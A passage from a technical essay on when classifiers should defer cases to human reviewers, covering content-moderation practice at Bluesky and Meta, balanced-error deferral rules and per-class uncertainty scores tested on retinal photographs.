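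Consistency is another reason. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit in which Reddit moderators disagreed on 23% of the comments that two of them had judged. Users who see their own post removed while similar ones stay up may feel singled out, and they find it harder to learn the rules.

Sending a contested post to a single reviewer doesn't solve this, because the outcome then depends on who is on duty. Venire instead predicts which cases will divide a team and recommends them for a vote by several moderators. In simulations on a large toxicity data set, using panels for a third of cases was nearly as consistent as using them for every case. On a smaller data set based on a real Reddit rule, it took panels for 60% of cases to get that close. Each panel review takes several people's time.

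Finding the contested posts requires a different signal from decision risk. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains a model to predict both toxicity and rater disagreement, and lets moderators choose how much disagreement triggers a review. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of a language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, then compared their verdicts and the similarity of their written reasons. On 1,000 comments, the pattern of verdicts and reasons ranked a comment with high rater disagreement above one without it in 72% of random pairs, while one copy's stated confidence did so in 61%.

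Reviewing every comment on which the copies split would have been far too broad, since fewer than four of the five agreed on 762 of the comments. The copies gave similar reasons but different verdicts on 127 comments, and this group had the highest average disagreement among raters. But Wawer and Chudziak caution that raters may also disagree because a comment is unclear, the conversation around it is missing or somebody made a mistake. More context might settle those cases, whereas a conflict of values needs a policy decision.

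A platform can include the value of human review for contested posts in its cost calculation. If it values a considered human decision on such a comment at 0.2, the net cost of a review falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The review band for these comments then widens to between 6% and 70%, so the sarcastic insult at 59% would go to a person. This makes the value judgment explicit and lets the platform count how many reviews it diverts from other posts.

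### Routing by category at Bluesky

Some platforms decide who handles a post largely by its category. The social network Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026) gives the share of each label that people applied by hand. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used the network's public records to measure how long after a post each label appeared. They also judged about 111 posts per label themselves to see how often they agreed that a labelled post was harmful.

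| Label | Applied by hand | Median delay | Labelled posts judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult ("porn" in the audit) | 1% | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | 3% | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Self-harm | 8% | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Nudity | 18% | 8.1 seconds | 94% |
| Threat | 100% | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Rude | 100% | 8.4 days | 51% |
| Intolerant | 100% | 13.0 days | 67% |

This routing depends on the class, but not on how serious a mistake would be. Bluesky says "rude" is its largest human workload, with about 295,000 labels in 2025, compared with about 16,000 for threats. It says it uses people because these labels require an understanding of context and culture, which is closer to the argument from disagreement than to decision risk. Self-harm is much more serious than rudeness, yet software applies most self-harm labels, mainly by scanning images.

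The low agreement on rude posts may partly reflect missing context. Nearly all of them were replies, and the researchers saw each one without the surrounding conversation. The long delay for threats includes the time before anyone reported the post, so it doesn't measure Bluesky's response time alone. Bluesky may also have handled some of the worst threats faster, since the posts it took down altogether had a median delay of 8.5 hours.

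Human review can't help with a post that never reaches a reviewer. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues judged 27 harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of these, all with automated labels. It had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts in the categories that people handle, although with so few posts the true detection rate could be as high as about 20%. The sample is also too small to learn almost anything about threats, since Bluesky applied one threat label for roughly every 89,000 posts in 2025 and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

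Besides using category as a criterion, Bluesky sends low-confidence automated flags to moderators, ranks user reports by severity and patterns of behaviour, and has a person review every appeal.

### Ranking reviews by severity and reach

The factors that Meta and the UK regulator Ofcom list for prioritizing content review do not include how unsure the model is. Meta (2024), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes ordering its review queue by how much harm a post could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of which concerned mild or harmless posts. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) gives posts related to terrorism and suicide as examples of what reviewers should see first. In a draft consolidated code from June 2026, Ofcom says that large or multi-risk services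 should consider how many people may see an item, how severe the harm could be and how likely the content is to be illegal.

Published formulas show how such a ranking can work. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) summarizes a method that Meta's researchers described, in which a post's value for review is

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity.

*QUEST* (2021), which simulates review queues, gives an example with separate weights for three categories of content:

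priority = predicted views × the largest of 1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂ and w₃p₃,

where p is the classifier's score for a category and w is its weight. Because the weights can differ by category, this score is not class-agnostic.

The expected-cost rule can also account for reach. If harm grows in proportion to views, a post with ten times the usual audience has ten times the miss cost, so the lower limit of its review band is a tenth as high.

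A priority score that multiplies severity by likelihood measures the expected harm of leaving a post up, not the benefit of reviewing it. The score keeps rising as a violation becomes more certain, while decision risk falls once removal is clearly right. A post that is 99% likely to be a threat would go to the front of the queue, even though the system could safely remove it without review. This matters less if the system handles clear violations first and sends only the harder cases to people, as Meta says it does.

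Meta is sending fewer cases to human reviewers. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of all human review requests, with a target of nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

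*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's new moderation systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. These overall figures don't resolve the employees' complaint because they don't show how the systems perform in less common languages.

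## Giving rare classes equal weight: balanced error

An overall error rate barely reflects errors on a rare class, because the class has so few cases. A classifier that labels all 10,000 of the platform's posts safe has an error rate of only 1%, yet it misses every threat. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, already called it well known that the usual error rate is a poor measure when one class is rare.

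Balanced error is the average of the error rates of the classes, or of groups of classes, each counted equally whatever its size. Worst-group error is the highest of those rates. If e_k is the error rate in group k and there are K groups, then

balanced error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K) ÷ K

worst-group error = the largest of e₁, e₂, …, e_K.

If we treat ordinary posts and spam as one safe group, the classifier that labels everything safe makes no errors on that group and misses every threat. Its balanced error is 50% and its worst-group error is 100%.

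### The cost implied by equal weights

One missed threat raises the error rate on threats by 1 in 100, while one false alarm raises the error rate on safe posts by 1 in 9,900. Balanced error therefore counts a missed threat as heavily as 99 false alarms. In general, it weights each error by the inverse of the group's base rate. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove that the best label under this weighting is the class with the largest value of

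probability of the class ÷ base rate of the class.

On the platform, this rule flags every post with a threat probability above 1%. These are the posts whose content is more common among threats than among safe posts.

Equal weighting therefore implies a choice of error costs, but it bases them on class size rather than harm. The platform's prices made a missed threat 20 times as costly as a false alarm, so without reviewers it would start flagging at a threat probability of 4.8%. If a crisis raised the share of threats to 10%, balanced error would cut the weight of a missed threat from 99 false alarms to 9, even though each threat would be as dangerous as before.

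Balanced error can also give more weight to less serious mistakes. Suppose the platform adds a class for posts with broken links, and 10 of the 10,000 posts belong to it. If every class counts equally, a mistake on one of them weighs ten times as much as a missed threat. The class with the more serious errors can also be the common one. In the river temperature test by Yu and colleagues, 55% of the days were warm, so balanced error would count a missed warm day as 0.8 false alarms, whereas the researchers had counted it as 33.

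Balanced error is also the same whatever a rare case is mistaken for. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) treats mistaking a rare class for a common one as riskier than the reverse. It measures the "False Head Rate", the share of cases from the rare ("tail") classes that the classifier assigns to common ("head") classes. This rate is closer than balanced error to the harm on the platform, where a threat labelled as some other dangerous category would still get attention.

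Equal weights make the most sense when serving each group equally is itself the goal, or when nobody can estimate the costs but everyone agrees that the rare classes matter. In *Balancing the Scales*, Cortes and colleagues caution that the fairness argument applies mainly where classes correlate with demographic attributes, and in many tasks they do not.

### How deferral changes the weights

When a system can defer, researchers usually compute each group's error rate over the cases the system keeps, so the weight of an error depends on how many of that group's cases remain. The two deferral policies compared earlier, which each made 180 errors on 9,000 posts, show how much this matters.

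| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats retained | 15 | 85 |
| Threats dismissed | 10 | 25 |
| Error rate on retained threats | 67% | 29% |
| Error rate on retained safe posts | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Balanced error | 34% | 16% |
| Weight of a missed threat, in errors on safe posts | 599 | 105 |

The same mistake counts almost six times as much under policy A, only because policy A sends more threats to reviewers. A fixed cost matrix cannot reproduce this effect because its entries do not change with the deferral policy.

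### The optimal rule

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, derive the best possible rule for this situation. They minimize

balanced error on retained cases + c × share of cases deferred.

Cases can't be treated separately here, as they can under Chow's rule, because deferring one case changes the denominator for every other case in its group. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore fix the denominators first, using an auxiliary variable α_k for each group. They require α_k to equal K times the share of all cases that both belong to group k and stay with the system. For given values of α, an error in group k has the constant weight 1 ÷ α_k, so the problem becomes an ordinary cost-sensitive one with a constraint on how many cases of each group the system retains. Each constraint adds a multiplier, μ_k, to the solution.

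Their Theorem 1 assumes that the class probabilities vary continuously and that the best system retains some cases from every group. Write p_y for the probability of class y, and α_y and μ_y for the values belonging to its group. The optimal label is the class with the largest p_y ÷ α_y, and the system should defer when

largest p_y ÷ α_y < sum over all classes of (1 ÷ α_y − μ_y) × p_y − c.

Rearranging the terms makes this easier to read. The sum of all the p_y ÷ α_y, minus the largest, is the expected weighted error of the best label. That is the decision risk when an error in group k costs 1 ÷ α_k. The system therefore defers when

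decision risk > c + μ₁ × P(group 1) + … + μ_K × P(group K).

This is the expected-cost rule with a surcharge on each review that depends on the group the case probably belongs to. Setting the derivative with respect to α_k to zero gives the size of the surcharge:

μ_k = e_k ÷ α_k.

The surcharge exists because deferring a case lowers a group's average error only if the system is more likely to get that case wrong than is average for the group. For example, if policy B deferred one more threat that the system would have flagged correctly, the error rate on retained threats would rise from 25 in 85 to 25 in 84.

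### Two classes

With two classes, each in its own group, the rule reduces to a constant threshold for each class. Let p be the threat probability, and let the subscripts t and s stand for threats and safe posts. The system labels a post a threat when p is above α_t ÷ (α_t + α_s), which is the share of threats among the retained posts. It defers when p lies between

(c + μ_s) ÷ (1 ÷ α_t + μ_s − μ_t) and (1 ÷ α_s − μ_s − c) ÷ (1 ÷ α_s + μ_t − μ_s).

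This is a review band like the one from the expected-cost rule, but its limits can be very different. At the platform's prices, the expected-cost rule reviews every post with a threat probability between 2% and 60%. Starting from policy B, deferring one more post lowers the balanced error only if the post's threat probability is between about 0.02% and 3.1%, even if reviews are free. Under balanced error, the system should flag a post with a 30% threat probability without review, because the post may well be a threat, and deferring it would then remove a correct decision from the average.

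With more than two classes, the threshold on the predicted label's weighted probability varies from case to case because it also depends on the probabilities of all the other classes.

### Why balanced training is not enough

A simpler idea is to train the classifier for balanced error and then apply Chow's rule to its outputs. However, in *Improved Balanced Classification*, Cortes and colleagues explain that class weights may have little effect once a model separates its training data perfectly, because it then has no errors left to weight. A common alternative, logit adjustment, adds the logarithm of each class's base rate to the model's raw output for that class during training, which pushes the model to separate rare classes from common ones by a wider margin. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) adds that weighting and resampling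 still rely on the same few rare examples.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that Chow's rule would differ from the optimal rule even if training worked perfectly. A model trained for balanced error outputs p_y ÷ base rate for each class, rescaled so that the values add up to one. Chow's rule therefore compares c with the decision risk divided by the total weight, while the optimal rule compares c with the decision risk itself.

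For example, take two posts with threat probabilities of 0.25% and 3.9%. The balanced model raises these to 20% and 80%, so Chow's rule treats the posts as equally doubtful. But weighting errors by inverse base rates gives the best label an expected weighted error of 0.25 for the 0.25% post and 0.97 for the 3.9% post, so reviewing the 3.9% post would prevent almost four times as much weighted error. Chow's rule also uses the base rates of the whole stream instead of the retained shares, and it has no surcharge.

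### The plug-in algorithm

Narasimhan and colleagues propose a method that leaves the training alone and inserts an ordinary model's probabilities into the optimal rule. For a target deferral rate, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way and take its class probabilities.
2. Choose a trial value for the multipliers. With two groups, only the difference between μ₁ and μ₂ needs a search, because the rest merges with the threshold.
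3. Start with a guess for each α_k.
4. Build the label rule and the deferral rule from these values, and set the threshold so that the system defers the target share of cases.
5. Count the cases of each group that the system retains in a sample, and update each α_k to match.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5. The experiments used ten rounds.
7. Try other multipliers, and keep the version with the lowest balanced error on held-out data.

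To minimize worst-group error instead, an outer loop runs this procedure repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the group with the higher error rate.

The updates in step 5 are a heuristic and might settle on poor values. On one data set, replacing them with an exhaustive search over α reduced the summary error on test data only from 0.291 to 0.284, a difference within the margin of error.

### The 2024 experiments

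The experiments used three image collections in which a few classes dominate: CIFAR-100-LT (100 kinds of object), ImageNet-LT (1,000) and iNaturalist (about 8,000 species). Classes with 20 or fewer training images formed the tail group, which made up 3%, 2% and 12% of the images, respectively. The table gives the area under the curve of balanced error against the share of images deferred, so lower is better. Group DRO is the training method Jones and colleagues used to help the worst group.

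| Method | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Chow's rule, balanced training | 0.359 | 0.213 | 0.111 |
| Chow's rule, group DRO training | 0.325 | 0.197 | 0.110 |
| Plug-in for balanced error | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| Plug-in for worst-group error | 0.287 | 0.198 | 0.108 |

The plug-in methods did much better than Chow's rule with the same underlying model. However, balanced training alone achieved about 70% of the plug-in's improvement on CIFAR-100-LT and 96% on ImageNet-LT. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from labelling rare classes more readily rather than from choosing better what to defer. The plug-in has the practical advantage of working on an existing model without retraining.

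Narasimhan and colleagues plot the head and tail errors without listing them, but the areas they report for balanced and worst-group error imply a figure for the worse group and another for the better group.

| Data set | Chow's rule: worse group | Chow's rule: better group | Plug-in: worse group | Plug-in: better group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 0.883 | 0.135 | 0.416 | 0.168 |
| ImageNet-LT | 0.685 | 0.133 | 0.248 | 0.162 |
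| iNaturalist | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.098 |

Under Chow's rule, the tail was clearly the worse group on ImageNet-LT. On CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, the plug-in for balanced error cut the worse group's error rate by more than half and raised the better group's by about 0.03, but that small rise affects many more images. If 3% of the retained images on CIFAR-100-LT belonged to the tail, then per 10,000 images the plug-in would make about 140 fewer errors on the tail and 320 more on the head. As expected, Chow's rule had the lowest ordinary error rate.

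Whether 140 tail errors matter as much as 320 head errors depends on what the classes are. The classes in these collections are objects and species, so the experiments measure errors on rare classes but not the harm those errors cause.

### Faster methods and later work

Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025), in *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*, found the plug-in slow and sensitive to the multipliers it tries. They drop the surcharge and rank cases by weighted decision risk alone, in three versions:

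- Static uses the inverse base rates as weights throughout.
- Filter-by-Class uses the same weights but defers an equal fraction of the cases under each predicted label.
- Adaptive updates the weights from the retained shares over 50 rounds.

They prove that such a rule is optimal if its retained shares match those of some optimal system, but a designer usually can't check whether they match. Dropping the surcharge is harmless if every group would have the same one, because a uniform surcharge only shifts the threshold.

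In a simulation that varied the base rate from 2% to 98%, tuning took 69 minutes for the plug-in, about 3 minutes for Adaptive, and almost no time for the other two methods. When the rare class made up 10% of cases and was more spread out than the common class, all four methods had similar balanced errors, well below that of Chow's rule. When the rare class was more compact, Static and the plug-in got worse as coverage fell below 70%, until they were no better than Chow's rule.

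Castro and colleagues also tested the methods on 26,182 images of lymph node tissue, a tenth of which showed tumours. All four beat Chow's rule down to about 80% coverage. Below that, Filter-by-Class did best and had almost no errors at 5% coverage, while the plug-in failed at about 30% and Adaptive at about 10%. The held-out set for tuning contained only about 290 tumour images, so at low coverage the methods that estimate retained shares had to do so from few cases.

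Later research has mostly moved to related problems. *Naturally Constrained Reject Option Classification* (2025) evaluates a separate rejection threshold for each class on ImageNet, wildlife photographs with many rare species, and remote-sensing images. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) study systems that choose among several experts, where the imbalance is between experts rather than classes. A router may send nearly every case to the expert that is best for most of them and overlook a specialist. Cortes and colleagues argue that extra class weights are particularly awkward in this setting because each expert already has its own cost for each case.

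### Lowering the error rate by deferring the hard cases

A system can reduce its error rate on retained threats without recognising any more of them. Suppose policy C defers 99 of the 100 threats, flags the last one correctly and makes 180 errors on the 8,999 safe posts it keeps. Its balanced error is 1%, compared with 34% for policy A and 16% for policy B. If the reviewers recognise every threat, policy C is also the safest of the three. But its balanced error does not show that the classifier found only one threat and left the other 99 to reviewers. If the system deferred the last threat as well, the error rate on threats would be zero divided by zero, which is why Theorem 1 assumes that some cases of every group remain.

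Many deferral methods already send a disproportionate share of the rare class to reviewers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods on seven two-class data sets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases. At 70% coverage, that class's share of the retained cases was less than half its base rate for 11 of the methods. In the most extreme case it was 0.375 of the base rate, so the system deferred about 74% of the rare class, compared with 30% of cases overall. The paper calls this a bias against the rare class and warns that reviewers may start to associate deferral with, for example, bad loan applicants.

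The cases that remain may also be the hardest to recognise, as under policy A. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) measured how often a model scored a random retained positive case above a random retained negative one. On a credit data set with 6.7% positives, this figure fell from 86% to 74% as deferring by the highest-probability score reduced coverage from 99% to 75%. Their own method chooses which range of scores to defer using separate bounds derived from the positive and negative cases. With it, the figure rose from 87% to 90%.

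Reporting each group's coverage beside its error rate would expose policy C. Another remedy is to divide each group's errors by all of its cases, as the critical miss rate does. Policy A's balanced error is then 5.9% and policy B's is 13.3%, which reverses their order. This also simplifies the theory, because the denominators no longer depend on what the system defers. The weights are therefore constant, the surcharge disappears, and the optimal rule is the expected-cost rule with inverse base rates as costs. Castro and colleagues' Static method is this rule. A platform that knows its real costs can use them instead of the inverse base rates.

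## Measuring uncertainty about one class at a time

The rules so far take the classifier's probabilities as given and account for how harmful a mistake would be. Another approach uses epistemic uncertainty, such as disagreement between versions of a model. In the earlier example, four versions gave a post a 0% probability of being a threat, and a fifth gave it 15%. Toure and Stephens measure this uncertainty separately for each class, so that a system can defer the cases where the versions disagree about a critical class.

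### Repeated samples and mutual information

One run of an ordinary network gives one list of probabilities for each case. Researchers commonly get several lists in one of three ways. They can train several networks from different random starting points, which is called a deep ensemble, or run one network many times with Monte Carlo dropout. They can also use a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight, and draw a new set of weights for each run.

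Let μ_k be the average probability of class k across the runs, and Var[p_k] its variance, the average squared distance from μ_k. The entropy of the averaged list, H(μ), measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the separate lists measures how ambiguous the case looks to each version, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the difference between them:

mutual information = H(μ) − average of H(p).

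*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) would reduce uncertainty about the label.

Suppose every version gives a post a 50% chance of being a threat. The averaged list and each separate list then have an entropy of 0.69, so mutual information is zero. If half the versions give 0% and half give 100%, the averaged list still has an entropy of 0.69, but each separate list has an entropy of zero, so mutual information is 0.69.

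Mutual information is class-agnostic, so it's the same whether the versions disagree about spam or about threats. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) also argues that it measures conflict between versions more than ignorance. If every version has learned to detect a chest drain instead of fluid around the lungs, they will all miss the fluid in an untreated patient who has no drain, and mutual information will be close to zero because they agree.

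### Splitting the disagreement by class

Toure and Stephens split mutual information by approximating entropy near the averaged list. For class k, entropy has a slope of −1 − ln μ_k and a second derivative of −1/μ_k. There are no cross-terms between classes, so the second-order approximation has separate terms for each class:

H(p) ≈ H(μ) − Σ (1 + ln μ_k)(p_k − μ_k) − Σ (p_k − μ_k)² ÷ (2μ_k).

Averaging over the runs removes the first sum, because the average of p_k − μ_k is zero. In the second sum, the average of (p_k − μ_k)² is the variance. This gives

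average of H(p) ≈ H(μ) − Σ Var[p_k] ÷ (2μ_k),

and therefore

mutual information ≈ Σ Var[p_k] ÷ (2μ_k).

The term for each class is its score:

C_k = Var[p_k] ÷ (2μ_k).

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, had already proposed the variance itself as a measure for each class. They also had unequal costs in mind, such as a disease with one subtype that needs expensive treatment. But variance has little room to grow when the average probability is close to zero. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so

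Var[p_k] = average of p_k² − μ_k² ≤ μ_k − μ_k² = μ_k(1 − μ_k).

The variance can be as high as 0.25 when a class's average probability, μ_k, is 50%, but it can't exceed 0.0099 when the average is 1%, however strongly the versions disagree. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression. Dividing the variance by 2μ_k changes its upper limit to (1 − μ_k) ÷ 2, which is close to 0.5 for a class with a very low average probability.

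The table compares two posts with the same spread across versions.

| Average threat probability | Standard deviation | Variance | C_k for "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0133 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

Both posts have the same raw variance, but C_k is about eight times as high for the first because a spread of four percentage points is much larger relative to an average of 6% than to one of 50%.

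A class can be rare in training without having a low predicted probability. In a test on clothing images, Toure and Stephens removed 90% of the training examples of one class. The model's average probability for that class fell only from 0.93 to 0.73. The raw variance nearly tripled instead of shrinking, and C_k rose about fourfold. Boundary suppression affects cases where the model gives a class little probability, whatever the class's base rate.

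### The skewness check and CBEC

The approximation is accurate when the versions' probabilities lie close to their average and fairly evenly on both sides of it. For a rare class, most versions often give almost nothing and a few give much more. Toure and Stephens test for this skewness by comparing the next term of the expansion with C_k:

ρ_k = |average of (p_k − μ_k)³| ÷ (3 × μ_k × Var[p_k]).

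They treat C_k as unreliable when ρ_k is above 0.3, but describe this limit as a practical tolerance that depends on the task.

The post with four answers of 0% and one of 15% fails the check. Its variance is 0.0036, so C_k is 0.06, and ρ_k is 1.0. Toure and Stephens also give an exact formula for each class's share of mutual information, the average of p_k ln(p_k ÷ μ_k). For this post, the exact share is 0.048, so C_k is about a quarter too high. The error can be much larger. If one version in 100 gives a post a 100% probability of being a threat and the others give it 0%, C_k is 0.495 and the exact share is 0.046.

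Toure and Stephens prefer C_k to the exact formula because the exact share also shrinks towards zero for improbable classes. But C_k approaches its upper limit for such classes only when the versions' predictions are very skewed, and then it no longer approximates mutual information. It could still be a good deferral score in those cases, but experiments would have to show this because the derivation no longer applies.

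For cases that fail the check, they propose a score called cross-boundary epistemic confusion, or CBEC. It pairs every safe class with every critical class and adds up

√(C_safe × C_critical) × max(0, −r),

where r is the correlation between the two classes' probabilities across the runs. The correlation is negative if versions that give more to one class tend to give less to the other.

Suppose a post has average probabilities of 0.50 for ordinary, 0.44 for spam and 0.06 for threat. If the versions differ only in how they divide probability between ordinary and threat, and each of those two probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.04, then r is −1 for that pair and CBEC is √(0.0016 × 0.0133) = 0.0046. If the versions differ only in how they divide probability between ordinary and spam, C_k for threat is zero, so CBEC is also zero.

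### The retinopathy experiment

Toure and Stephens tested these scores on 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections. About 70% showed no disease and 7% mild disease, the two safe grades. Another 16% showed moderate disease and 6% severe disease, the two critical grades. No patient had photographs in both the training and test sets. A Bayesian network graded each of the 7,948 test photographs 30 times, and its average probabilities gave the right grade for 79% of them. But it gave safe grades to 655 of the 1,777 critical photographs, and labelled 107 of the 455 severe cases as having no disease.

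Ten deferral scores were compared by plotting the retained false negative rate against coverage. The area under this curve is the average rate over all coverages, so a smaller area is better.

| Score | Area under the curve | Retained false negative rate at 80% coverage | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger C_k of the two critical grades | 0.285 | 0.302 | 82.7% |
| Sum of C_k for the critical grades | 0.327 | 0.321 | 83.1% |
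| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.335 | 84.0% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 | 83.8% |
| Mutual information for each critical grade against the rest, summed | 0.452 | 0.367 | 83.8% |
| Variance, summed over all grades | 0.457 | 0.341 | 84.0% |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 | 84.2% |
| Larger variance of the two critical grades | 0.606 | 0.379 | 84.2% |
| One minus highest probability | 0.639 | 0.439 | 84.6% |
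| Sum of variances for the critical grades | 0.650 | 0.409 | 84.3% |

The larger C_k did best on both safety measures but had the lowest accuracy. Scores based on raw variance for the critical grades did about as badly as entropy. Toure and Stephens attribute this to boundary suppression, since the average probability of severe disease was only about 0.06.

The area under this curve is a poor guide to safety. Deferring photographs at random would keep the retained false negative rate at about 37% at every coverage, giving an area of about 0.37. Eight of the ten scores, including entropy and mutual information, have a worse area than that. Yet at 80% coverage, the system would dismiss about 524 critical photographs under random deferral and roughly 410 under entropy. Entropy has a worse area because it also defers many critical photographs that the classifier would have recognised.

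Per-class scores might also help diagnose errors. Severe cases that the model labelled "no disease" had nearly the same average mutual information as those it labelled moderate (0.024 and 0.027). But C_k for the moderate grade was 0.012 in the first group and 0.005 in the second, while C_k for "no disease" was 0.008 in the first and 0.013 in the second. Toure and Stephens interpret these as two kinds of confusion that need different training data. Some of the difference probably comes from the formula, because dividing by μ_k lowers the score of whichever class the model predicts.

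### Counting all the missed cases

The best C_k score is barely better than entropy on the critical miss rate. It deferred 27.2% of the critical photographs at 80% coverage. If it had deferred fewer than about 23% with the same retained rate, it would have dismissed more critical cases than entropy did.

The reported rates also imply roughly which critical photographs each score sent to reviewers.

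| | Larger C_k | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical photographs deferred | 484 | 594 | 748 |
| Of these, ones the classifier would have dismissed | 265 | 254 | 242 |
| Of these, ones it would have recognised as critical | 219 | 340 | 506 |
| Critical photographs the system dismissed | 390 | 401 | 413 |
| Other errors left with the system | 710 | 629 | 592 |

All three scores caught about the same number of would-be misses. The C_k score deferred far fewer of the critical photographs that the classifier could recognise by itself, so it was better targeted within the critical grades. But most of the reviews this freed up went to safe photographs, where they did little to reduce errors.

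Compared with entropy, the C_k score left about 23 fewer missed critical cases but 118 more errors of other kinds, including false alarms, mild disease labelled as none, and severe disease graded as moderate. If the estimates are right, the exchange is worthwhile when a missed critical case is more than about five times as harmful as one of the other errors. That ratio seems reasonable for disease that threatens sight, but a difference of 23 misses is close to the margin of error.

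### Dropout and ensembles

The ranking of the scores changed when Toure and Stephens repeated the test with two other ways of sampling the model, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the same area measure as before, and its last row gives the share of severe photographs that passed the skewness check.

| | Bayesian network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critical C_k | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
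| Larger critical variance | 0.606 | 0.424 | 0.408 |
| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | Not tested |
| Severe photographs that passed | 63% | 22% | 85% |

CBEC had the smallest area with both alternatives. With dropout, plain entropy came second, and at 80% coverage it had the lowest retained false negative rate of the ten scores, 0.294 compared with 0.316 for CBEC. Toure and Stephens suggest that entropy did well because it includes ambiguity, which mutual information leaves out.

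Toure and Stephens blame skewness for the poor result of C_k with dropout, and recommend C_k when the critical classes pass the check and CBEC when they don't. The ensemble's results don't fit that advice, since C_k did worse than mutual information and much worse than CBEC even though the ensemble passed the check most often. They think the correlation in CBEC captures something that a score for a single class misses. That is plausible, but it leaves no reliable way to choose between the two scores in advance.

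The benefit of dividing by μ_k also looks less general than the first experiment suggests. Toure and Stephens report that, with the ensemble, C_k had a 12.9% smaller area than raw variance, but they compare the larger of two C_k values with the sum of two variances. Using the larger value for both measures gives areas of 0.390 for C_k and 0.408 for variance, a difference well within the margin of error. At 80% coverage the gap is wider, with retained false negative rates of 0.314 for C_k and 0.362 for variance.

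An even simpler score did about as well as C_k on the Bayesian network. Toure and Stephens merged the four grades into "safe" and "critical" and computed ordinary mutual information for the two groups. The area was 0.284, compared with 0.285 for the best C_k score. Merging the safe classes before computing the score, which also put post 2 ahead of post 1, may therefore provide most of the benefit. Toure and Stephens left this score out of the main comparison because it is not part of their method and was sometimes undefined when a probability was close to 0 or 1. Setting 0 × ln 0 to zero usually prevents this problem.

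### The missing expected-cost baseline

None of the scores that Toure and Stephens tested uses error costs, and none ranks photographs by their average probability of critical disease. The experiments therefore can't show whether disagreement between versions improves on the expected-cost rule.

This matters because C_k depends on the average probability as well as on disagreement. Suppose the versions disagree equally about every case when their answers are expressed as log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), with a small standard deviation of d. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by about μ(1 − μ) times as much, so

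Var[p] ≈ μ²(1 − μ)² × d²

C ≈ μ(1 − μ)² × d² ÷ 2.

With equal disagreement, variance is largest at an average probability of 50% and is the same at 5% as at 95%. C_k is largest at an average of one-third and is 19 times as high at 5% as at 95%, so it favours cases the classifier is likely to dismiss over those it already flags. The expected-cost rule does the same when a miss costs more than a false alarm. Some of C_k's advantage over raw variance may come from this preference, which a system could get from the average probability alone.

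C_k and expected cost can also rank posts differently. Suppose two posts have average threat probabilities of 1% and 4%, both with a standard deviation of one percentage point. C_k is 0.005 for the 1% post and 0.00125 for the 4% post, so the 1% post comes first in the queue. At the platform's prices, the expected cost of dismissal is 1 for the 1% post and 4 for the 4% post, and a review costs 2, so only the 4% post is worth reviewing.

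### What disagreement can add

The expected-cost rule uses only the average threat probability, so the spread between versions doesn't change its decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues generally that a decision-maker who has specified a loss doesn't have to choose an uncertainty measure arbitrarily, because the lowest expected loss is itself one. On the platform, that measure is the decision risk.

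Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, reach a similar conclusion for deferral. They recommend using total uncertainty rather than its epistemic part, and measuring it with the same loss as the task.

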